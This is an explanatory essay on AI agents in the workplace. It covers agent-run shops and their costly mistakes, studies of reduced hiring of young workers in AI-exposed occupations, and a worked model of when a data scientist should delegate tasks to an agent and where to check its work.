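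The café's daily business went worse. Within about a month it had taken in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setup. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days the café had too much bread, and on others the agent ordered it too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs attributed the duplicate orders to the agent's limited memory, because it forgot what it had already bought.

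Memory does not explain all of the agent's mistakes. It also bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison (2026) relays this story in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* and adds that the baristas began displaying the strangest purchases on a shelf. Seven months after opening, the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the computing cost at least as much as customers spent, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

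The losses at these two shops are weak evidence that agents cannot run a shop, because neither can be compared with a human-run shop on the same street with the same budget. New shops often lose money at first, and a person might also have failed to sell board games and books about AI in that part of San Francisco. In August Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older and less capable than Fable 5.2, so a better model might do better with the same lease. The agents' mistakes are better evidence. The agents could do most of the tasks on a manager's list, but they forgot their own decisions and did not know things that anyone in the room could see.

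The trial tested relationships with suppliers even less. An agent can negotiate terms with a potter whom Carson has introduced, but a few months is too short to learn whether the potter would give the agent more time to pay after poor Christmas sales.

### Who answered for the shop

The dismissal at Andon Market shows how Luna and the people at Andon Labs divided the work when a decision could hurt someone. An employee had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only given warnings and arranged extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

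Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works in the shop and guarantees their pay. It says it does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. This protection is sensible, but it means the agent was never answerable for its staff during the experiment.

Andon Labs also bears the financial risk. The $100,000 belonged to the company, which also signed the lease, so the landlord will bill it if the shop closes early. Luna, the agent, told Sherwood News that "the store's success or failure is on me", but it had nothing of its own to lose.

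Garicano, writing in Silicon Continent, thinks this is a large part of what managers are for. His example is a building site where the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. No contract covers the clash, so somebody needs the authority to settle it. People accept such decisions more readily from someone they can sue, sack or publicly blame. An agent might well propose a good schedule for the wall, but neither the freelance projects nor the shops show whether the plumber would accept it if there were nobody to complain to.

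More businesses run by agents may soon provide evidence. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, software that lets people hand a company over to agents with access to its email, phone and bank account. Like Andon Labs now, anyone who does so will be responsible for the lease while an agent makes most of the decisions.

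## Hiring in occupations whose tasks are being delegated

Most employers who use agents delegate some tasks to them and keep their staff. If losing a task does not end a job, employment data should show occupations surviving while the work in them changes. The data show this so far, but an occupation can survive while employing far fewer people.

Take an invented call centre with 100 staff, who each spend 120 hours a month on the phone. They answer 60,000 calls a month, lasting 12 minutes on average. A chatbot then takes over 40 percent of the calls. It gets the simple ones, which used to last 6 minutes, and leaves people with 36,000 calls that last 16 minutes. The number of staff the centre needs is now

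calls × minutes per call ÷ minutes per person = 36,000 × 16 ÷ 7,200 = 80

A chatbot handles 40 percent of the calls at a centre with 100 staff, but it replaces only 20 people because the calls it handles are short. If better service or a growing business then increases the difficult calls left to staff by a quarter, the centre needs 100 people again.

The centre may not have to dismiss anyone. If 30 of its 100 workers leave in a normal year, it can get down to 80 by replacing only 10 of them, which cuts hiring by two-thirds. If 30 percent of the remaining 80 leave the following year, the centre has to hire 24 people, so hiring mostly recovers although the 20 jobs do not come back. The change would not show up in layoff figures, and the first year's vacancies would make it look much worse than it was.

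### Young workers on American payrolls

A hiring slowdown mostly hurts people who do not have a job yet. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for a slowdown in the payroll records that ADP keeps for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

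They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young people in exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

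The gap has widened since the first version of the study in August 2025, but by less than the headlines suggest. That version reported a gap of 13 percent, using a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. On the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap was already 15 percent and grew by four percentage points in about a year.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations were less likely to leave or lose their jobs than before, much as in the invented call centre.

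For their closest measure of delegation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to compare occupations in which people mostly have Claude do the task with those in which they mostly work through it with Claude. Where the share of automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent more. The difference was about 4 percent for workers in their late twenties and close to zero for those over 50. A higher share of collaborative use was not associated with a similar fall.

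Base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed occupations. One possible reason is that AI removed both easy and expert tasks, and these two changes push wages in opposite directions in Autor and Thompson's theory. Another is that employers are slow to change salaries. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

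Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure. They involve more office work and more work that can be done from home, and more of their workers have degrees. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore re-estimated the gap, adjusting for these differences. The estimates below compare 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, so they differ slightly from the 19 percent above.

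| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains little. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the final estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gap. The interpretation depends on why education matters. If AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment correctly removes a separate cause. It is hard to separate these explanations with the data because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any of the least exposed occupations.

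Some of the decline began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations held up unusually well early in the pandemic, then fell relative to their employment in the least exposed ones. The relative fall since the mid-2020 peak is about 30 points, of which about 13 reversed the earlier boom. But a return to normal should have ended in late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that.

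The most serious doubt is whether the gap is as large outside ADP's customers, which tend to be bigger firms. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024 and could have been zero, while the comparable gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points. So there is good evidence that hiring of young people weakened in exposed occupations at ADP's customers, but much weaker evidence for a gap of that size across the country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. In its own study of the labour market, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but suggestive signs that hiring of young people had slowed.

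### Danish firms with and without chatbots

The American study identifies which occupations AI could affect but not which firms use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) had data on which firms use AI in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, customer support specialists, lawyers and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations through December 2024.

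Their method compares changes among those who adopted chatbots with changes among those who did not:

estimated effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

Early-career employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. If junior employment fell by, say, 3 percent both at firms that encouraged chatbots and at firms that did not, the estimated effect would be zero, which is roughly what they found. Firms that had adopted chatbots also did not hire or lose staff differently from other firms. For workers who used chatbots, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction.

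In Denmark in 2024, work changed even though pay did not. Of the workers who used chatbots, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8 percent had taken on new tasks because of them, and where employers did promote them, about 17 percent had. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for its use. This is fairly good evidence that a job can absorb a change in its tasks, at least when the AI is a chatbot that a person consults.

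Humlum and Vestergaard published this version under a new title in March 2026, but its employment records still end in 2024, when few firms were using agents. The American data run 18 months longer, and the gap widened in that time.

Timing explains only part of the difference between the studies. Suppose every advertising agency expects AI to write first drafts soon and stops hiring trainees, including agencies that have not bought any AI software. AI would have caused the fall in hiring, but a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would show no effect. The comparison would also show no effect if high interest rates had led every agency to stop hiring. The Danish result is strong evidence against the idea that firms began using chatbots and then needed fewer juniors, but weaker evidence against the idea that firms cut back because they expected AI to do the work or lost customers to a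 competitor that uses it.

The American comparison, by contrast, would detect a fall caused by expectations, but it would also pick up the effects of anything else that changed office work and not kitchen or construction work. Repeating the Danish study with records from 2026 and separate questions about agents would help more than another comparison of occupations.

### What 58 of Anthropic's customers said

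Employers can say why they hired fewer people, which payroll records cannot show. For *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the researchers chose the companies for variety and do not present them as representative.

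The reported gains from AI went mostly into producing more. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that, of the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut costs and 7 percent helped employees directly. One start-up estimated that it would need four times as many people without AI.

Two-thirds of the companies covered in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) were hiring less because of AI, while only two described cutting a position and laying off the person in it. Most of the hiring reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. One company used an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 percent. Ten companies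 hired more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

The interviews covered only customers of the company that conducted them. Firms that tried Claude and gave up are missing, so the sample probably overstates both the gains and the effect on hiring. Managers also had to guess how many people they would have hired without AI, and they may have been more comfortable blaming AI for a hiring freeze than blaming poor sales. The interviews are useful for showing how companies reduce their need for staff, but the two-thirds figure can't be taken as an estimate for American business.

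The 58 companies made few layoffs, but layoffs don't include contractors who lost work. Nine of the companies had cut their use of outside contractors, including for software, customer service and legal work. Faisal adds that offshore contractors were particularly affected. When an American company cancels a contract with a foreign call centre, any resulting layoffs are made by the call centre and aren't counted as the American company's.

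### Call centres

Customer service is a good place to look for such losses because companies already contract much of it out. The best-known claim came from Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats in the assistant's first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna used outside firms for this work, so most of the 700 were not its own employees. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had stopped most hiring in 2023 and was letting the company shrink as people left.

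In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It did not take the chats back from the assistant, though it is often described as having replaced its staff and regretted it. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna did change its view of the remaining work, and of whether a customer who wants a person should be able to get one.

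All these figures come from Klarna, which had an interest in looking efficient to investors both before and after it went public in September 2025. As in the invented call centre, the assistant presumably got the easier chats, so handling two-thirds of them would be less than two-thirds of the work.

A count of staff across the whole industry can also mislead if the industry would otherwise have grown. Suppose call-centre employment falls by 5 percent over three years in which it would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year. It ends up about 13 percent below where it would have been (0.95 ÷ 1.03³ ≈ 0.87). AI may not explain the whole gap, because companies can also cut customer service when business is slow.

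The effect may differ between countries too. A company that uses a chatbot for simple calls may move the rest from an expensive country to a cheaper one. The number of jobs could then grow in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, even if the world total fell. The offshore contracts that Anthropic's customers cut suggest that this does not always happen.

### Learning a job without its easiest tasks

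Junior staff do simple tasks partly because their labor is cheap and partly because they learn from the work. One of Anthropic's customers decided it could do without junior analysts once executives could use AI to write their own database queries. Neely objects that writing and defending those queries teaches junior analysts what to question in the results. The executives get their numbers sooner, but in a few years the company may have nobody who can tell when the numbers are wrong.

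If a firm delegates trainees' tasks to AI agents and hires fewer trainees, it will have fewer experienced staff years later, but the first year's accounts won't show this. For example, a law firm might hire 20 trainees a year, of whom five are still there and ready to run a case eight years later. If it hires only eight a year, it can expect two. For the first eight years it saves money and has no fewer experienced lawyers than before. It also has a reason to let other firms do the training, because a rival can hire away the people it has trained. If every firm reasons like this, there will be too few experienced lawyers to hire.

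Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They distinguish codified knowledge, which people learn from books and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for experienced workers holds after adjusting for education, but the one for beginners does not. If the pattern is real, employers want more people who already have tacit knowledge but are hiring fewer who would have to acquire it.

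The shortage might never come, because agents may be able to do experts' work too by the time today's missing trainees would have become experts. AI could also help people learn faster or enter jobs that used to be closed to them. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, especially to office and IT support, and that the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But too few users switched to raise average pay, and people who change occupation for a better job often earn more even without a chatbot.

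Some companies in Anthropic's interviews responded by giving employees broader roles, so that one person could manage a whole workflow, or by moving staff to tasks that AI had turned into bottlenecks, such as reviewing code. These changes use the judgement employees already have, but they don't by themselves help beginners develop it. Anthropic itself has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

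Huxiu describes law firms where AI now writes the first draft of some documents, and junior lawyers review it with senior ones to build their judgement. A trainee may learn more this way than from drafting alone, because she hears why the senior lawyer objects to a clause, but she may also learn less, since a person who has never written a contract can find it hard to notice what is missing from one. Joint review also takes more of the senior lawyer's time. If a senior lawyer could check a draft alone in 20 minutes but needs an hour to go through it with a trainee, the firm spends an extra 40 minutes of its most expensive labour on training. Clients used to pay for that training because it happened while trainees drafted their documents.

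## A data scientist's five steps: what to hand over and where to check

A law firm that lets AI write first drafts has to decide how closely its lawyers should check them. Lawyers' time is expensive, so this decision largely determines how much the firm saves. The same problem comes up wherever one piece of work feeds into the next.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by the economist Mert Demirer and four colleagues, uses a data scientist as its example. She defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. Each of these five steps is a task because it has its own result.

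Suppose the data scientist works for a company that manages 4,000 flats. The head of lettings wants to know why more tenants are leaving after their first year, and the directors will use the answer when they set next year's rents. She has an agent that can query databases, write code and draft text. She has to decide which steps to give it and after which ones to check its work.

### Eight criteria

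Two papers supply most of the criteria. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) tries to explain what people are willing to hand over. It groups the possible reasons into four factors: the person's motivation to do the task herself, the task's difficulty, its risk, and her trust in the AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues) is an engineering design proposal rather than an experiment, and it lists eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it.

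| Criterion | What she should ask | Lubars and Tan | Tomašev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Would two people agree on whether the result is right? | – | subjectivity |
| Access | Can the agent reach the data and tools it needs? | – | resource requirements |
| Reliability | How often does the agent get this right? | trust (machine ability), risk (uncertainty) | complexity, uncertainty |
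| Verification cost | How long would I need to find out whether it is right? | – | verifiability |
| Cost of error | What happens if someone acts on a wrong result? | risk (impact) | criticality |
| Reversibility | Can I undo it? | – | reversibility |
| Private context | Does it depend on things nobody wrote down, or that the agent should not see? | – | contextuality |
| Human decision | Does a person have to decide or sign? | risk (accountability) | constraints |

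The match is approximate. Lubars and Tan ask whether people need an explanation before they trust an AI, for example, which is related to verification cost but says nothing about how long a check takes. (The machine-learning rubric of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock is narrower than either.)

The table has no row for motivation, but it may need one when a junior data scientist would learn a lot from building the analysis herself.

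*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the effort of checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Copying fields out of a document is slow, but comparing the copy with the original is quick, so a tool saves time even if someone checks everything. When checking takes nearly as long as deciding, the tool saves little. The paper also recommends asking a vendor whether the tool can detect its own errors and whether a reader can trace its citations. The data scientist could similarly ask her agent to link every number in the report to the query that produced it.

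Tomašev and colleagues add two rules about the size of a task. If a result is too subjective or takes too much effort to check, the delegator should split the task into smaller pieces until each one can pass a precise test. For a short, safe and predictable task, such as looking up when one tenant's lease ends, it can make sense to skip the whole procedure, because explaining, supervising and checking also take effort.

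### What people hand over in practice

People do not apply these criteria very consistently. Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 survey answers on 100 tasks, including cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. Respondents chose among four levels, from no AI to full automation. No task had an average answer of full automation, and respondents most often wanted a person to lead while the AI helped. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI, and was lower for tasks that need creativity or social skills. None of the three components of risk had a statistically significant correlation with it after correction for multiple comparisons.

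The respondents also agreed with each other only slightly more than if they had answered at random. Few of them can have used anything like today's agents in 2019, so their answers were mostly about an agent they had to imagine.

Three years later, *Task Delegability to AI* (Cvetkovic and Bittner) asked 93 people, mostly postgraduates, the same questions about 14 research tasks. Trust was again the best predictor of their choices about delegation, and the statistical model fitted the answers better without the risk factor. But the choices did depend on the task.

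*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) logged what 73 students did, whereas surveys record what people think they would do. The students had to create, read, update and delete posts and user accounts on a website's administration pages, and 50 of them could ask an AI assistant to do any of these tasks. Those students sent the assistant about as many messages for a deletion as for a simple lookup, although the researchers had expected them to keep destructive operations for themselves. Differences between students accounted for half of the variation in use of the assistant.

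This does not prove that people ignore risk. Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive, because a count of messages cannot show whether someone worded a deletion request more carefully. The posts also belonged to a website built for the study, so a wrong deletion hurt nobody.

People may be more careful when their own work is at stake. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's study of how people use its programming agent. Experienced users more often let the agent continue without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. Most of the agent's actions were low-risk and reversible, which may be because people withhold dangerous actions from the agent or because programming involves few irreversible ones.

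Staying involved seems to help. In a study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 248 people used an agent as a daily assistant for tasks like booking flights and making payments. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that the quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected both trust and how well the user and agent performed together.

An employer therefore should not rely on staff to keep the risky steps for themselves. Dizon and colleagues recommend building safeguards into the agent instead, with previews, confirmations and ways to undo a change. The letting company could give the agent a login that can read the lease database but not alter it, so there would be no changes to undo.

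Their study also fits the idea that some tasks are too short for delegation to save much time. The tasks took roughly 50 seconds each, and students told to rely on the assistant clicked far less than those without one but were not significantly faster.

### Grading the steps

The grades below apply to the question about departing tenants. They are judgements, and a different company could reasonably change some of them.

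| | Define the question | Fetch the data | Build the analysis | Draft the report | Present it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | no, this step sets it | yes | mostly | mostly | partly |
| Access | needs the head of lettings | needs a login | yes, once it has the data | yes | needs to be in the room |
| Reliability | doubtful | high | fairly high | high | doubtful |
| Verification cost | high | low | fairly high | fairly high | no check possible beforehand |
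| Cost of error | high | high | high | high | moderate |
| Reversibility | until work starts | yes | yes | until she sends it | no |
| Private context | a lot | some | some | some | a lot |
| Human decision | yes | no | no | she approves it | yes |
| Hand it over? | no | yes | depends on the next step | yes, with a full check | no |

Defining the question is the worst step to delegate, even though it looks like the smallest. For example, the head of lettings may never have considered whether a tenant who moves to another of the company's flats counts as leaving, and the answer depends on what the directors plan to do. An agent can usefully list the possible meanings, but if it picks the wrong one, later checks are unlikely to catch the mistake, because whoever checks the report will compare it with the question as written.

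Fetching the data, by contrast, is easy to check, because she can compare the number of leases and the total rent with the accounts in a few minutes. The agent does need to know some local facts, such as that the company moves former tenants' records to an archive after a year. Someone has to write these down once.

The data scientist presents the findings live, and a director may ask whether she would raise the rents herself. The agent can make the slides and suggest likely questions. But she will have to defend her answer, and the directors will want someone to come back to if it turns out to be wrong.

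The data scientist can easily correct the draft report until she sends it, so it makes sense for her to approve it just before then. The analysis is harder to grade, and whether to hand it over depends on how the report will be used.

### One check at the end

In the AI chain that the paper illustrates, an agent fetches the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report, and the data scientist checks only the report.

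Demirer and colleagues assume that if the report is wrong, the agent starts again, and the person checks again, until the result is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected number of attempts N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − q)N, because there is always a first attempt and, with probability 1 − q, she is back where she began. That gives N = 1/q. The agent has to get every step right for an attempt to succeed, so for independent steps q is the product of their success rates:

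expected human time = checking time ÷ (success rate of first step × … × success rate of last step)

The checking time is that of the last step alone, and it includes the time to give the instructions.

Suppose the data scientist takes 40 minutes to do the analysis by hand. The agent gets it right 80 percent of the time, and checking the agent's analysis separately takes 35 minutes. Writing the report by hand would take her three hours, and checking the agent's report takes 100 minutes. If the analysis is sound, the agent gets the report right 90 percent of the time.

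| Arrangement | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| She does both by hand | 40 + 180 | 220 |
| She does the analysis, AI drafts the report | 40 + 100 ÷ 0.9 | 151 |
| AI does both, and she checks each | 35 ÷ 0.8 + 100 ÷ 0.9 | 155 |
| AI does both, and she checks only the report | 100 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9) | 139 |

On its own, the analysis takes the data scientist 40 minutes by hand and 44 with the agent. Delegating it as part of the chain still saves time, because it raises the expected checking time from 111 to 139 minutes, which is 28 minutes more, and spares her the 40 minutes of work. If the agent fetches the right data 95 percent of the time, delegating that step too adds only 7 minutes, so the three-step chain takes 146. Fetching the data herself would take 30 minutes and bring the total to 169.

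The result depends heavily on the agent's reliability. If the agent got the analysis right only 60 percent of the time, the two-step chain would take 185 minutes. The break-even point is about 74 percent. Below that, she does the analysis herself, so improvements in the agent's analysis save her no time. Improving the agent from 50 to 70 percent leaves her time at 151 minutes, while improving it from 75 to 95 percent cuts her time from 148 minutes to 117. Demirer and colleagues think this may help explain why firms can invest in AI for some time before they see much return.

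A chain can save time even if it includes a step that the agent usually gets wrong. In the paper's example, the first of three steps would take a person 25 minutes, and the agent does it correctly 95 percent of the time. The second would take her 6 minutes, and the agent succeeds only 30 percent of the time. The agent succeeds at the third 90 percent of the time, and checking the result takes her 4 minutes. Chaining all three takes her 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes on average, compared with 35.4 if she does the first two herself. She rejects about three attempts out of four, but each takes only four minutes to check.

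This seems to contradict Peyman Shahidi, who co-wrote the paper and says in Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that a single task that is very hard for the AI will "undermine the entire operation." Both can be right, because the damage depends on how long the check takes. If it takes 100 minutes, a step that succeeds 30 percent of the time would lengthen the data scientist's chain to 370 minutes.

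The order of the steps also matters, since only adjacent steps can share a check. In another of the paper's examples, two steps suit the agent and two do not. If the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, the agent can do both in a chain, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Shahidi compares lecturers with tutors, who do similar things. A lecturer prepares her material in one go, but a tutor has to respond to the student every few minutes, which breaks up any chain.

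The formula underestimates how long the chain takes because it treats every attempt as independent. An agent that does not know about the archive of former tenants will leave them out every time. Suppose she gives the agent one try and does the work by hand if it fails. The chain then takes 100 + 0.28 × 220 = 162 minutes. Doing the analysis herself and letting the agent try the report once takes 40 + 100 + 0.1 × 180 = 158 minutes, so the chain is no longer faster. She would do better to find out why an attempt failed before she asks for another.

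The formula also counts only human time, so it treats the agent's computing as free. Computing may cost almost nothing for a report, but the gift shop in San Francisco shows that this isn't true of every task.

### Errors that pass the check

Demirer and colleagues also assume that the person always recognises a bad result. If she misses some of them, wrong reports get through and somebody acts on them. Let T be the checking time, q the chance that an attempt is right, m the share of bad results she misses, and L the cost of a bad result that gets through, measured in minutes of her time. Each attempt now ends in acceptance with probability q + (1 − q)m, so

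expected cost = (T + (1 − q) × m × L) ÷ (q + (1 − q) × m)

If she misses nothing, m is zero and this becomes the original formula. If she misses one bad report in ten, the chain delivers a wrong report 3.7 percent of the time. If she also does the analysis herself and makes no mistakes in it, the rate falls to 1.1 percent.

| Cost of an error that gets through | She does the analysis | Chain |
|---|---|---|
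| 1 hour | 151 minutes | 136 minutes |
| 10 hours | 156 minutes | 156 minutes |
| 100 hours | 216 minutes | 358 minutes |

So the chain is better when errors cost little and clearly worse when they cost a lot. A hundred hours at $60 an hour is $6,000, or $1.50 for each of the company's flats, and a misjudged rent increase could easily cost more than that.

The comparison assumes that she is perfect at analysis. If 2.7 percent of her own analyses contained an unnoticed error, the two arrangements would be equally safe, and the chain would be quicker. So she should have a rough idea of how often she gets a step wrong before she keeps it for safety.

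It is hard to say whether missing one bad report in ten is realistic, but people do miss errors of the kind that matter here. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) looked at two agents that answer business questions from company data. A human reviewer passed nine results that the researchers marked as failures after a second, automated check. Five were database queries with the wrong filter. In the other four, an agent calculated a measure of forecast quality but misread it, reporting that forecasts were well calibrated when they were consistently too low. The reviewer did not know the measure well and accepted the agent's reading.

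All nine cases looked fine. The automated check found them because someone had given it the full queries and a description of the correct filters, knowledge that the reviewer had not applied. Nine cases from one reviewer do not give an error rate, but they suggest that the person who checks the report on tenants should understand the lease database, and that good prose does not help in judging the numbers.

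A better display may not be enough, even setting aside the limits on reviewers' attention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who checked an agent's work with a redesigned display found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. For the data scientist, this would reduce T but leave m unchanged.

Sometimes she could skip the check. A check that catches every error is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the time an error would waste, exceeds the time the check takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses this rule to test an AI reviewer on drafts about three companies' quarterly results. Checking every relevant line takes nine lookups. The researchers count each lookup as three minutes and an error that escapes as ten hours, so a complete check is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 27 minutes ÷ 600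 minutes = 4.5 percent. An agent that fetches the wrong data 5 percent of the time would be barely above that threshold, while the data scientist's two-step chain, which is wrong 28 percent of the time before she looks, is far above it.

### Does a longer chain take longer to check?

The case for chains assumes that a report takes as long to check when the agent also did the analysis as when the data scientist did it herself. Demirer and colleagues say this explicitly about their example, but it is the least convincing part of the argument. When the agent does the analysis, she has to find out roughly what the numbers should be and why it left out the student flats, which she would already know if she had done the analysis herself.

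In a footnote, the paper considers a fixed amount of extra checking for every step in the chain. It says that a longer chain would still save time as long as this extra is less than the added step would cost on its own. That is not quite enough in the data scientist's case, because the longer chain also fails more often. If checking takes e minutes longer, the chain beats the alternative only when

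(100 + e) ÷ 0.72 < 151

which means that e has to be below about 9 minutes. The analysis costs her 40 minutes on its own, so an extra 20 minutes would satisfy the footnote and still make the chain the worse choice. If she gave the agent's analysis the full 35-minute check each time, the chain would take 188 minutes, more than any other arrangement except doing everything by hand.

Some evidence suggests that people do go back to earlier steps. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 analysts who checked analyses written by AI. Those comfortable with code read the code. Others relied on plain-language explanations, or returned to the original data when they were unsure where an intermediate result had come from. For biologists who map cells, the original source is an image of the tissue, and looking at it again is slow. This makes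 a fixed checking time hard to believe when the analysis is new to the person checking it, though the evidence doesn't show how many minutes checking takes. A fixed time is more plausible for a report that the data scientist produces every month, because she knows what normal results look like.

Checks in the middle of a chain can help if they take little of her time. Suppose an automatic test after the analysis checks, for instance, whether the tenants who left and the tenants who stayed add up to the number of leases. If the test catches half of the bad analyses and the agent redoes those before it starts writing, the share of sound analyses that reach the report rises from 80 to 89 percent, and her expected time falls from 139 to 125 minutes. If she does the check herself, it saves time only if it takes less than ten minutes. Automatic tests are one way to combine chains with the advice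 to split work until each piece can pass a test, because they don't take up her time.

She could also pay for a second opinion. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents repeated the design of a study in which 164 teams of researchers had each analysed data independently. The work took a few days and cost $1,558, and a separate agent rechecked the code and claims of every analysis. Two of the agents ran out of budget and one produced nothing. At that price, the letting company could have several agents analyse the departures separately and have the data scientist look only at where they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

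### Do AI tasks cluster in real work?

If firms use chains, the tasks that people give to AI should be next to each other more often than by chance. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in the O*NET task lists, using 2025 data from the Anthropic Economic Index to identify the tasks people use AI for.

They also needed the order in which people do the tasks, which O*NET does not record, so they gave the language model GPT-5-mini the full task list for each occupation and asked for the most reasonable order. In that order, runs of AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be an AI task if its neighbour was one. That gap fell to 4 to 6 points when they adjusted for differences between groups of occupations or between types of activity. After those adjustments, tasks two places away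 made little difference.

An invented order is an obvious weakness. A language model may put tasks together because they sound alike, and similar tasks may suit AI equally well, which would create clusters that do not exist in anyone's working day. The researchers tested the model on processes whose order is known:

| Test | Documented business processes | Records of work as it happened |
|---|---|---|
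| Material | 345 short processes | 8 logs with 215,715 cases |
| Neighbouring steps in the right order (chance: 50%) | 70% | 68% |
| Whole sequence exactly right | 24% | – |

GPT-5-mini's orderings clearly reflect something of how work proceeds. But the model reversed nearly a third of neighbouring pairs, and the theory is about neighbouring steps. Some of its mistakes came from misleading labels. In one university's travel claims, it put "Request Payment" first, as if an employee were asking for money, but this was the finance system's second-to-last step. The model may do better on O*NET's task descriptions because they are fuller.

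A second test avoids the problem by using only sequences that people had written down. The American Productivity & Quality Center, a membership organisation, publishes lists of the steps in business processes such as procurement and after-sales service, in the order in which practitioners do them. Runs of AI steps in these lists averaged 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 after shuffling. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. This test also has a weakness, because the lists do not record any use of AI. The researchers matched each step to the O*NET task with the most similar wording, but only 15 percent of the steps had a close enough match, and they counted the rest as work without AI.

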